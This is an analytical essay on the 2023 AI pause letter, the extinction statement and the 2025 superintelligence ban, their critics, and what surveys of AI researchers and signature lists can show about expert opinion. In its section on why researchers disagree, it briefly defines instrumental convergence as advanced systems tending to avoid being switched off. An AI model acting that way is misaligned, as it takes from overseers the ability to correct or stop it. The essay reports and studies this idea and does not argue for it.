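The first footnote of the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that a language model strings words together according to how often they appear together, without reference to meaning. They also warned about the energy large models use, the prejudices they absorb from the internet, and readers' habit of seeing a mind behind fluent text. Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs at Google in the dispute over the paper. The footnote lists Mitchell as "Shmitchell", a pseudonym she adopted because Google had told its employees to take their names off the paper.

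The four answered FLI on 31 March 2023, two days after the letter's release, in *Statement from the Listed Authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI Pause" Letter*. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media. They thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. The harms they wanted regulators to address already existed:

- companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to build their products
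- synthetic media spread prejudice and damage the sources people rely on for information
- a few people are gaining power, which makes society more unequal

They argued that blaming "powerful digital minds" relieves the companies of responsibility, because it treats the harm as something the machines will do by themselves. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also read FLI's hope that a pause would give society a chance to adapt as implying that people must adapt to whatever the companies build, and they rejected that idea.

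Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made a related case in *A Misleading Open Letter About Sci-Fi AI Dangers Ignores the Real Risks*, published the day the letter was released. They focused on more immediate risks than FLI did. They were more worried about people trusting tools that give wrong answers than about the flood of machine-made propaganda FLI feared. In response to FLI's question about losing control of civilisation, they pointed to security holes in chatbots that companies were already connecting to people's email and other applications.

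FLI could answer that its letter covered many of these harms, and that most of its measures for governments would apply to the products of 2023. The disagreement is mostly about whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this question in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), with survey experiments on 10,800 people. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses. Throughout, participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

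These results count against the simplest form of the objection, but they don't apply to the form that matters most to Gebru and her colleagues, which is about legislators' time and donors' money. A parliament that spends a session on superintelligence has less time for labour law, even if its voters can worry about both.

### The researchers who objected to being cited

Reuters reported that Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, were unhappy that FLI had cited their work. They had written two of the twelve works in the footnote. Several of the other works were by supporters of the letter, including Russell and Tegmark.

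Tegmark told Reuters that citing someone only meant claiming that the person endorsed the sentence with the citation, not the whole letter. That is a fair rule, but FLI broke it by citing *Stochastic Parrots* for the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. Bender and her colleagues could not have endorsed that claim without contradicting their paper. *Stochastic Parrots* describes the risks of systems that they believe have no such intelligence, including the risk that people will credit those systems with intelligence.

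Dori-Hacohen does not dismiss extinction risk, though the Reuters story alone could suggest that she does. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), she and Benjamin Bucknall argued that the AI of the time could already make existential threats worse, for instance by affecting how societies deal with climate change or nuclear weapons. She told Reuters that AI did not need to reach human-level intelligence to do this. She agreed with some of FLI's points but objected to how it had used her work. Two months later she signed the one-sentence statement, and the Center for AI Safety lists her among its AI scientists. That statement fits her paper much better than FLI's letter did, because it mentions neither human-level intelligence nor a pause.

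### Too weak, or too vague

Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter because he thought it understated the seriousness of the situation and asked for too little. He gave these reasons in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in Time on the day the press began covering the letter. He also wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed.

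He argues that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under conditions like today's, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies, because nobody knows how to make such a system care about people. Researchers needed more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thinks making superhuman AI safe might take half as long. People can learn from failure in most engineering problems, but he expects the first serious failure with superhuman AI to kill those who might have learned from it. He therefore thinks a six-month pause would make almost no difference.

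Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down large chip clusters, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and that they should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

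The most serious objection to Yudkowsky's proposal is that it could cause the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent. A nuclear power that does not share his estimate of the risk would see an attack on its data centre as an ordinary act of war. The proposal makes sense only to someone who is nearly certain that superhuman AI would be fatal, and a government that put the chance at 5% would reasonably refuse. Yudkowsky would say that such a government has the probability wrong, and that a treaty is less likely to need enforcing if countries are ready to enforce it. Two months after his article in Time, which ranked preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, he signed a sentence that puts AI "alongside" nuclear war.

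Refusals of this kind continued after 2023. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a forum post, describes an attempt to collect signatures for a global ban from people who have worked on AI safety, mostly outside the leading companies. Some declined although they agreed with the view expressed, and the choice of a single word can decide whether such people sign. One suggested wording called for "some form of global ban or pause", which the post defends on the grounds that a pause could be indefinite and a ban could be temporary.

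Altman objected that the pause letter lacked technical detail. He told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that he agreed with moving cautiously and being more rigorous about safety, but that the letter was not the best way to do it. He added that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, which it was not and would not be "for some time". In May he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start training it within the next six months.

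By Altman's account, OpenAI was going to do most of what FLI asked anyway. It would have lost little by agreeing, unless it objected to making the pause public and verifiable. Altman was right that the letter did not define the threshold, but he knew how much computing power had gone into GPT-4 and could have supplied the number himself.

Bill Gates, whose name someone had also forged, told Reuters that asking one particular group to pause would not solve the problem, and that he did not understand who was supposed to stop or whether every country would agree to. He did sign the CAIS statement, which does not call for a pause. The Future of Life Institute generally replied to such objections that it had never expected full consensus on such difficult issues, and it was content that its own signatories did not agree with it "a hundred percent". That is a sensible attitude to signatories, but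 it gives companies no guidance on what to switch off.

The company heads' refusal in 2025 had a different basis. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Max Tegmark wrote that he had personally invited the chief executives of all the American frontier companies to sign the superintelligence statement, and that none did. He divided people who care about AI safety into two camps. One holds that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or weak regulation, so it is better for responsible people to build it first. The other holds that nobody should race to build it. People from both camps had signed the May 2023 statement, since its sentence about extinction risk was compatible with either view. Tegmark admitted that an employer's interests do not always predict a person's camp. He was a campaigner whose invitation had just failed, but his account explains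 the bottom half of the table's last two columns better than a change of mind would, because Altman and Amodei could think the risk real and still believe that their own companies should be in front.

### Silent for other reasons

Hinton worked at Google when FLI released the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. He told the New York Times on 1 May 2023 that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had left. He then clarified in writing that he had resigned so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. Google had not made signing impossible, since three researchers from DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, signed the letter.

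Hinton did not sign the March 2023 letter, partly out of discretion about his job and partly because he disagreed with its demand. He told CNN the day after the Times story that he had not signed because if people in America stopped, people in China would not. He signed the extinction statement two months after the letter, so his earlier absence was not a sign of confidence in AI.

Musk never explained why he was not on the May 2023 list, but doubt about the danger is an unlikely reason. Fortune (2023) reported that he had warned that AI could "go Terminator" and had presented his new company, xAI, partly as a way to prevent human extinction. Two xAI co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed. CAIS may not have asked Musk, or may not have wanted his name at the top because of how it had affected coverage of the pause letter. Neither CAIS nor FLI has published the names of the people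 it approached.

Before the pause letter came out, Marcus wrote in a newsletter post called *AI Risk ≠ AGI Risk* that unreliable AI in wide use could help terrorists or spread propaganda, and that this might contribute to a nuclear war or a deliberate pandemic. He thought very many people could die without humanity being wiped out. Someone with those views can urgently want strict rules and still hesitate to sign a sentence about "extinction".

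### The rival statements of 2023

Critics and moderates also published their own statements. The first came on 5 April 2023, a week after the pause letter, from 19 current and former leaders of the AAAI, the field's professional society. In *Working Together on Our Future with AI*, they described benefits in health care, education and science, but also said that AI makes mistakes and biased recommendations, threatens privacy, gives bad actors new tools and will affect jobs. They asked for more research and for cooperation between companies, universities, governments and civil society, and did not mention a pause or extinction.

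The AAAI letter was more moderate than FLI's but did not really oppose it. Eric Horvitz signed the AAAI letter and then, eight weeks later, the CAIS statement. The AAAI letter resembles FLI's 2015 letter, which Horvitz had also signed, except that the AAAI's leaders were more specific about what could go wrong.

The British Computer Society (BCS), the UK's professional body for people who work in information technology, took the opposite side. More than 1,300 people signed its open letter of 18 July 2023, which said that AI is "not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a transformative force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". The signatories wanted Britain to lead in professional and technical standards, with a code of conduct and properly funded regulation. Fortune presented the letter as experts playing down a nightmare of evil robot overlords,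 a phrase from the society's chief executive, Rashik Parmar.

The BCS letter, like the CAIS statement, offers little argument. Its signatories did not explain why AI could not threaten humanity, and their second claim, which depends on people getting the decisions right, does not address what happens if they get them wrong. According to the BBC, the signatories came from business, universities, public bodies and think-tanks, and none ran a major AI company. Many presumably knew more about using AI than about building frontier models. The society also sets professional standards for computing, so it was recommending something it provides. The letter does show that many people in the industry were willing to contradict the CAIS statement publicly, seven weeks after its release.

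On 31 October 2023, the day before the first global summit on AI safety, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. LeCun and Ng were among the more than 70 initial signatories, and the total later passed 1,800. The signatories were responding to proposals that only a few licensed companies should control the most capable models. They conceded that people can abuse openly available models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the belief that tight proprietary control is the only protection from society-wide harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

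The 2023 Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness argued that openness lets independent researchers study the risks, helps regulators monitor large systems, and makes it easier for new companies to compete. The main objection is that nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Openness helps with ordinary software because defenders can fix a flaw and send everyone the new version, but a person who has downloaded a model to design a pathogen will not install the update. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the model is, and the signatories had a good case that the open models of 2023 were not very dangerous.

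LeCun's employer, Meta, gave away its Llama models and would have suffered under strict licensing, so the charge of self-interest applies to this side too. The statement calls for openness to be "a global priority", the phrase CAIS had used for reducing extinction risk. It doesn't deny that risk, so a person could consistently sign both statements.

### Where the refusers stood by 2026

LeCun's views had not softened by November 2025, when Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model to automate much of a cyberattack. He accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate open models. At the end of the year he left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. At the start of 2026, Ng proposed a stricter test for AGI, in which a system would have to do several days of ordinary computer work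 as competently as a skilled person, partly to counter exaggerated claims about how close AGI was.

Bender published *The AI Con* with the sociologist Alex Hanna in 2025, and still regards both the promises and the warnings of superintelligence as hype. Yudkowsky did not move closer to the moderates either. He and Nate Soares argued for a worldwide halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and colleagues at MIRI followed it with the draft treaty.

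The people who changed their positions had accepted the danger but declined to support a pause. Hinton had thought it pointless to stop while China continued, but he signed the call for a prohibition in October 2025, as The Decoder reported. Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposal for a slower pace in September 2026, but none of the three company heads has accepted a halt.

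## What surveys of AI researchers find

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. He took the result as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. But that majority would include both researchers who want companies to move more carefully and those who want them to shut down their training runs, so very few of them may want a stop. Without the sample size, the response rate and the exact question, we also can't treat the figure as the opinion of the whole field.

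If the 2026 figure is representative, opinion has moved a long way. In October 2023, about half a year after the pause letter, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed (only 5% "much slower"), 27% the current speed and 38% a faster one. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked whether companies should develop AI as quickly as possible. Four in ten researchers were against and 29% were in favour, according to Tech Brew (2025). The 2024 result is not necessarily a step towards the 2026 one, because a researcher who was happy with the current speed would also have rejected "as quickly as possible".

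### The AI Impacts survey

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run this survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, so the answers can be compared over time. Grace had not published the 2024 results by October 2025, when she answered her critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the 2023 survey is the latest with full results. It predates every model that companies now sell.

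For the 2023 survey, her team looked for the contact details of everyone who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They wrote to about 20,000 people and offered $50 for taking part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In total, 2,778 people responded, or about 15%.

Nearly all respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the first, they had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second had three versions, and each respondent saw one at random.

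| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming machines that outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people are unable to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

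The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% on the first question to 51.4% on the one about control.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers in the second row and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, so no single figure represents what AI researchers think. Kauk also put the same question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' did, but 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, so the models are probably repeating human estimates and do not provide an independent opinion.

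About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. So most AI researchers were optimistic, and many of the same people saw a real chance of catastrophe.

### How the wording changes the answers

In the table, researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI by any route. Losing control is only one such route, so extinction that way can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Nobody contradicted themselves, since different people answered each version, but two random groups of this size would rarely differ so much by chance. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The jump in the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the effect, because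 people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The means differ by only about three percentage points.

A 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect. Its researchers told some participants about unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to give the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in the usual way, a reduction that would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

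Grace doubts that this undermines her results because, as far as she knows, the effect has been observed only once. She also points out that someone who really believes in a one-in-a-million chance, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5. That is a good answer to the idea that researchers meant a tiny number and wrote a larger one, but a weaker answer to the possibility that many of them had no number in mind until asked. In that case, the format of the question could have strongly influenced their answers. Grace treats the answers as rough guesses, but thinks they are worth having because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and because governments act on some guess about the future whether or not they write it down.

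It is also uncertain what the respondents were imagining, since three of the four questions combined extinction with disempowerment and the fourth gave extinction only as an example. Some commented on other disasters, and in Grace's experience AI researchers often express more concern about those than about extinction. She concedes that calling the results a "risk of extinction" can be misleading.

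### Who answered and who did not

Thomas Dietterich, the second signatory listed on the 2015 research letter, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told *Scientific American*, for its article "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He argued that framing questions this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

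Grace replied that half of the respondents had to rate everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. If the questions had annoyed many people, she would also have expected them to quit partway, but 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. People can view the first three pages without answering, and about 15% of those who did so then left, but extinction comes up only on the third page.

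Dietterich's own case shows that some researchers decline to take surveys because of their opinions. In the 2024 survey, Grace gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to say how common this is.

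Concerned researchers may also have been more willing to take part. Grace's strongest evidence that they did not produce the headline result comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said it had been a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it a little or very little, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. AI Impacts can therefore rule out the theory that a few committed activists pulled the median up, but this also means that much of the evidence for the 5% comes from people who had hardly considered the question.

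Her team also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher risk estimates than others. More responses from this group would probably have raised the overall figure.

These checks are better than those in most surveys of researchers, but they can't replace the missing answers. About 1,020 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The share of the 20,000 who hold that view could be anywhere from 5%, if nobody who ignored the invitation agreed, to above 90%, if all of them did. The estimate of about 38% depends on assuming that people who did not answer resemble those who did. That assumption is reasonable here, since the invitation hid the topic and the payment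 gave indifferent people a reason to reply. It would not be reasonable for a letter, because people sign a letter for its content.

Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports the answers of people who came to a public event about existential risk from AI and were asked a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their average before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. Self-selection probably explains much of this gap but not all of it, because the attendees were not AI researchers, chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later.

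Survey results also depend on which experts are asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were roughly ten times as high as those of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 people, and most of its eligibility criteria involved working or publishing on AI governance, safety or risk. Each participant spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years, which let them express uncertainty that a single percentage hides. Of the 826 people whose invitations the organisers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey, a higher rate than Grace's. The other 109 participants came through channels where the number of people reached is unknown. Such a panel is well suited to comparing risks,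 but it is a poor guide to how worried ordinary AI researchers are, because many of its members chose AI risk as a career.

### The UCL survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the UCL team of O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticised Grace for asking researchers for probabilities. They argued that this treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that it "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" among them. The second objection is hard to square with answers that ran from 0% to 100%. But the team had a point, because a respondent who must put a number on extinction has no chance to say that something else matters more.

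A 2024 survey included an open question that let researchers describe, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. Between 20 June and 22 July, the survey team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those with recent papers on the preprint server arXiv. The papers came from four AI-related categories, so the invitations also went to people who apply AI in other sciences and to social scientists who study it. The team analysed 4,260 surveys, 3,718 of which included an answer to the open question. They sorted these answers into about 50 categories, placing each answer in up to three.

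No single worry dominated. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3% of researchers named existential risk, and another 4% wrote about alignment and control. Many people who fear extinction do so because of problems with alignment and control, so it would be fairer to say that somewhere between 3% and 7% put this group of dangers first, which is still a small minority.

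Karanam's team found that few AI researchers worry about extinction most. The headline of her article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, goes further than this finding, because researchers can be concerned about extinction without it being their greatest worry. Misinformation is already happening, whereas most researchers consider extinction unlikely, and it is natural to name the certain harm first even if the uncertain one would be far worse.

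The answers to UCL's other questions fit that reading. About 87% of the researchers thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Respondents to Grace's survey were similarly optimistic, but also gave substantial probabilities of catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others, in which the largest group, about 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

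The two teams disagree about whose sample is better. Grace compared her response rate of 15% with a UCL rate of 4%, while the UCL team reports 7.6%. Both UCL figures are correct, because 7.6% of the people invited started the survey and 4.3% ended up in the analysis. Grace's 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question. The fairest comparison is between people who finished, about 14% for Grace and 5% for UCL. Her rate was still much higher, but less than three times UCL's instead of nearly four times.

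Grace also criticised UCL for leaving out a fifth of the completed surveys and for not reporting any attempt to measure how non-respondents differed. The UCL team kept only people who had ticked a consent form, which partly answers the first criticism but not the second. O'Donovan and colleagues call theirs a "convenience" sample, offered no payment and wrote only in English. But they reached a wider range of people than Grace did, including many who never publish at the top conferences. Their list is more suitable if "AI researcher" means anyone who works with AI in research, while Grace's is more suitable if it means the people who develop the methods.

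### How both surveys can be right

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers who answer both questionnaires, 3 would write "extinction" when asked what worries them most. When asked for the probability of extinction, 38 would give 10% or more, 20 would give exactly 5%, and 42 would give less than 5%.

Three headlines now describe these people accurately:

- Only 3% of AI researchers are most worried about extinction.
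- Nearly four in ten AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction.
- The typical AI researcher puts the chance of extinction at 5%.

The third headline holds because, when the 100 estimates are ranked from lowest to highest, the middle two are both 5%. A fourth headline, "AI researchers see a one-in-six chance of extinction", is also possible. If the 42 sceptics all say 0% and the 38 most worried say 40% on average, the mean is 16.2%, the same as in Grace's survey. The headline would then describe the mean fairly, although hardly any of the 100 may have given that estimate.

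Even if all 3 who wrote "extinction" are among the 38, the other 35 think there is at least a 10% chance that humanity will end and still worry more about something else. This isn't necessarily irrational. They may expect the danger to come long after their own lifetimes, or think other people are better placed to deal with it. Some may never have taken their own estimate seriously. Identifying this group requires a survey that asks both questions.

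The example is invented, and the real surveys reached different researchers in different years. The example shows only that the surveys' results are compatible, so they don't imply that one team miscalculated.

### Why researchers disagree

In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field looked for reasons why one researcher puts the risk at 0% and another at 70%. He found that the experts fell roughly into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. That idea is central to most arguments for extinction risk, and the 2015 research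 document used it without naming it.

The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field concluded that people who want to communicate the risks should start by explaining the basic ideas. That would help if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern. But someone who finds the whole subject implausible has little reason to learn its vocabulary, so the lack of concern could equally be the cause. LeCun, for one, knows these arguments well and rejects them. With 111 respondents and a single round of questions, the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

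In August and September 2025, Field and two colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from frontier AI companies and universities about AI that automates AI research. Twenty of the 25 considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems for their own use. Nearly all wanted more transparency from developers, but they were split on whether governments should set red lines. Field returned to these interviews a year later in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026).

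The company researchers and the academics agreed that AI could improve itself, but the academics were more sceptical that progress would then become explosive. The company researchers' knowledge of unreleased models may explain the difference, and so may their financial stake in rapid progress.

Among Field's interviewees, the people closest to frontier models were more confident that something extraordinary was coming. The UCL team expected the opposite, that the people closest to a technology would be more uncertain about it than people one step removed, an idea they summed up as "distance lends enchantment". Twenty-five interviews can't settle the matter, especially as many of the academics qualified for an interview because they had published on recursive self-improvement. Few people publish on a subject they think is unimportant, so this selection also limits what the figure of 20 out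 of 25 can show about the field.

### Support for the letters' claims

The 2015 letter asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. In 2016, about half of the researchers in Grace's survey thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. That share rose to 69% by 2022 and was 70% in 2023, so most of the increase came before the 2023 letters.

The Asilomar principles are harder to test because the surveys did not include them. The survey results directly support one principle, which states that there is no consensus on the upper limits of future AI. In an AAAI survey of 475 people, 76% thought companies were unlikely to reach artificial general intelligence by scaling up the approaches of the time, but a sizeable minority did not.

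Most researchers probably did not support the pause letter's demand. The closest survey question was Grace's on the pace of progress, and the 35% who preferred slower progress were well short of a majority. Counting only the 5% who chose "much slower" would understate support, since a six-month halt takes up only a tenth of the question's five-year period and "somewhat slower" describes it quite well. The letter's call for more regulation was more popular. A Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts found that they, like the public, wanted more of it.

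The surveys give more support to the CAIS statement, provided that "a global priority" means one priority among several. At least half of Grace's respondents put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5% or more, and most people who believe that about any danger would want governments to work on reducing it. The UCL answers are consistent with the statement, because signatories did not have to rank extinction first, but they weigh against citing it as proof that extinction is the field's main concern. Most of the pause-letter signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not expect an apocalypse either.

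Support for the October 2025 prohibition is the least certain. In the AAAI survey, 77% would prioritize designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, but that preference falls well short of support for a ban. The majority that Sandle reported in November 2026 is more recent and more directly relevant, but it includes everyone who would be satisfied with a slowdown, so the share who would support a prohibition is presumably smaller. The surveys are more informative about the statement's first condition, that development should wait for "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe. In 2023 most researchers expected AI to turn out well, but their estimates of the chance of disaster ranged from zero to near certainty, so there was no broad consensus that superintelligence would be either safe or fatal.

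## What a list of signatures can and cannot show

Katja Grace could compare the researchers who answered her survey with those who didn't, because she had a list of everyone she had asked. Readers of an open letter see only the people who signed. What they can infer about everyone else depends on the letter's wording, whom the organiser approached, and why people sign or don't sign.

### Wording and breadth

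Dan Hendrycks kept the extinction statement to one sentence because he thought a long list of proposals would dilute it. The five texts differ in how much danger they assert and how much they demand, so they allow a rough test of whether vaguer texts draw broader expert support. The table lists them from least to most demanding. Its last two columns cover eleven prominent people: Bengio, Hinton, Russell, LeCun, Ng, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Musk, Marcus and Yudkowsky.

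| Text | Danger it asserts | What it demands | Confirmed signatures | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, 2015 | Unnamed "pitfalls" | More research | 7 | 4 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | A risk of extinction, of unstated size | Priority for reducing it, by any means | 7 | 0 |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Possible catastrophic or existential risks | Cooperation and strict controls, with no enforcement | 5 | 6 |
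| Pause letter, March 2023 | Profound risks and an out-of-control race | A halt of at least six months, plus new regulation | 4 | 0 |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Dangers up to extinction, but only in the preamble | A prohibition with two conditions for lifting it | 3 | 5 |

Letters that demand more have fewer confirmed signatures, but the same isn't true of letters that make stronger claims about the danger. The extinction statement makes the bluntest claim and ties for the most confirmed signatures. Vagueness therefore seems to go with more signatures when it is in the demands, but not when it is in the description of the danger.

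The evidence is thin, though. Only the two texts from 2023 have a complete record, and the unconfirmed cases could in principle raise the 2025 statement's count from three signatures to eight. The two 2023 texts also had different organisers, and Hinton left Google between their release dates. An organiser could run a much better test by sending two wordings to random halves of the same mailing list.

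Strong assertions may still put some people off signing, though not always the same people as strong demands do. Marcus signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did the opposite.

Signature totals mostly reflect who was eligible to sign. FLI publishes the name of anyone who passes its checks, whereas CAIS lists AI scientists and "notable figures". The most demanding text has by far the most signatures, but that is weak evidence that stronger demands attract more support.

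The 2015 letter is the broadest example. Besides the researchers, the Future of Life Institute lists Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, as a signatory. Yudkowsky, who later wanted governments to track every AI chip sold, also signed. Since both men could sign the letter, their signatures show very little about what either of them thinks.

### What each clause costs

Suppose 1,000 people sympathise with a planned letter, and each clause puts off 10% of those who would have accepted everything before it. One clause leaves 900 potential signatories, five leave 590 and ten leave 349. Real losses would probably be smaller, because someone who dislikes one clause often dislikes others.

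Removing contentious clauses also makes signatures less informative, because readers learn something about the signatories only from clauses that some people would have refused to sign. Nate Soares made this kind of complaint about *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI employees' statement of July 2026, in a clause-by-clause critique that Mowshowitz reproduced. The statement opens by saying that AI could greatly improve the future but that this is not guaranteed, which hardly anyone would dispute. Soares compared the signatories to engineers who fear a bridge will collapse and begin their warning by mentioning better commutes. He wanted them to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research "accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that version, but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures.

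Yudkowsky described the same trade-off as a signatory. In *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, he told Sullivan that the extinction statement was "a tent large enough to include me", and that it sounds true both to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who expects AGI to kill everyone by default.

Readers have to guess each signatory's specific views. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, argued in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* that the CAIS statement's wording was bound to cause alarm and should have been more specific. He favoured reducing any risk and was not hostile to the signatories, many of whom he had met. But if CAIS had described how extinction might happen, it would have lost signatories who had a different scenario in mind.

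### From names to a share of the field

The number of signatures on a statement is weak evidence of how many people in a field agree with it. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, and the organisers reach 500 who agree with the statement, 60% of whom sign. The statement gets 300 signatures whether 4,000 researchers in the field agree with it or only 1,000 do.

| | Widespread view | Minority view |
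|---|---|---|
| Researchers who agree | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Those who agree and hear from the organisers | 500 | 500 |
| Signatures | 300 | 300 |
| Researchers who agree but do not sign | 3,700 | 700 |
| Share of the 9,700 non-signers who agree | 38% | 7% |

Both versions produce the same 300 names. If the signatures are genuine and the signatories mean what they sign, at least 3% of the field supports the text. The list cannot show whether the true figure is, say, 10% or 40%.

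The organisers could settle the question by asking a random sample of researchers. If they wrote to 500, about 200 would agree with the text in the first version and 50 in the second. With the same 60% signing rate, they would collect 120 names or 30. A reader who did not know the signing rate could still see that at least 24% of those asked supported the text in the first case and at least 6% in the second. The letter would have fewer names, and probably fewer famous ones, but it would be much better evidence of how widely researchers agree with it.

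The minimum level of support that a real list establishes can be very low. CAIS labels around 310 of its signatories as AI scientists. If all 310 were among the roughly 20,000 researchers Grace invited to her survey, they would be 1.6% of that group, a small fraction of the support her results suggest.

The lists mainly show that some leading figures in AI are willing to endorse these warnings publicly. Showing this doesn't require knowing what share of researchers signed. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures in 2023 were enough to disprove the claim that no serious AI researcher worried about extinction.

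### The audience at Harvard

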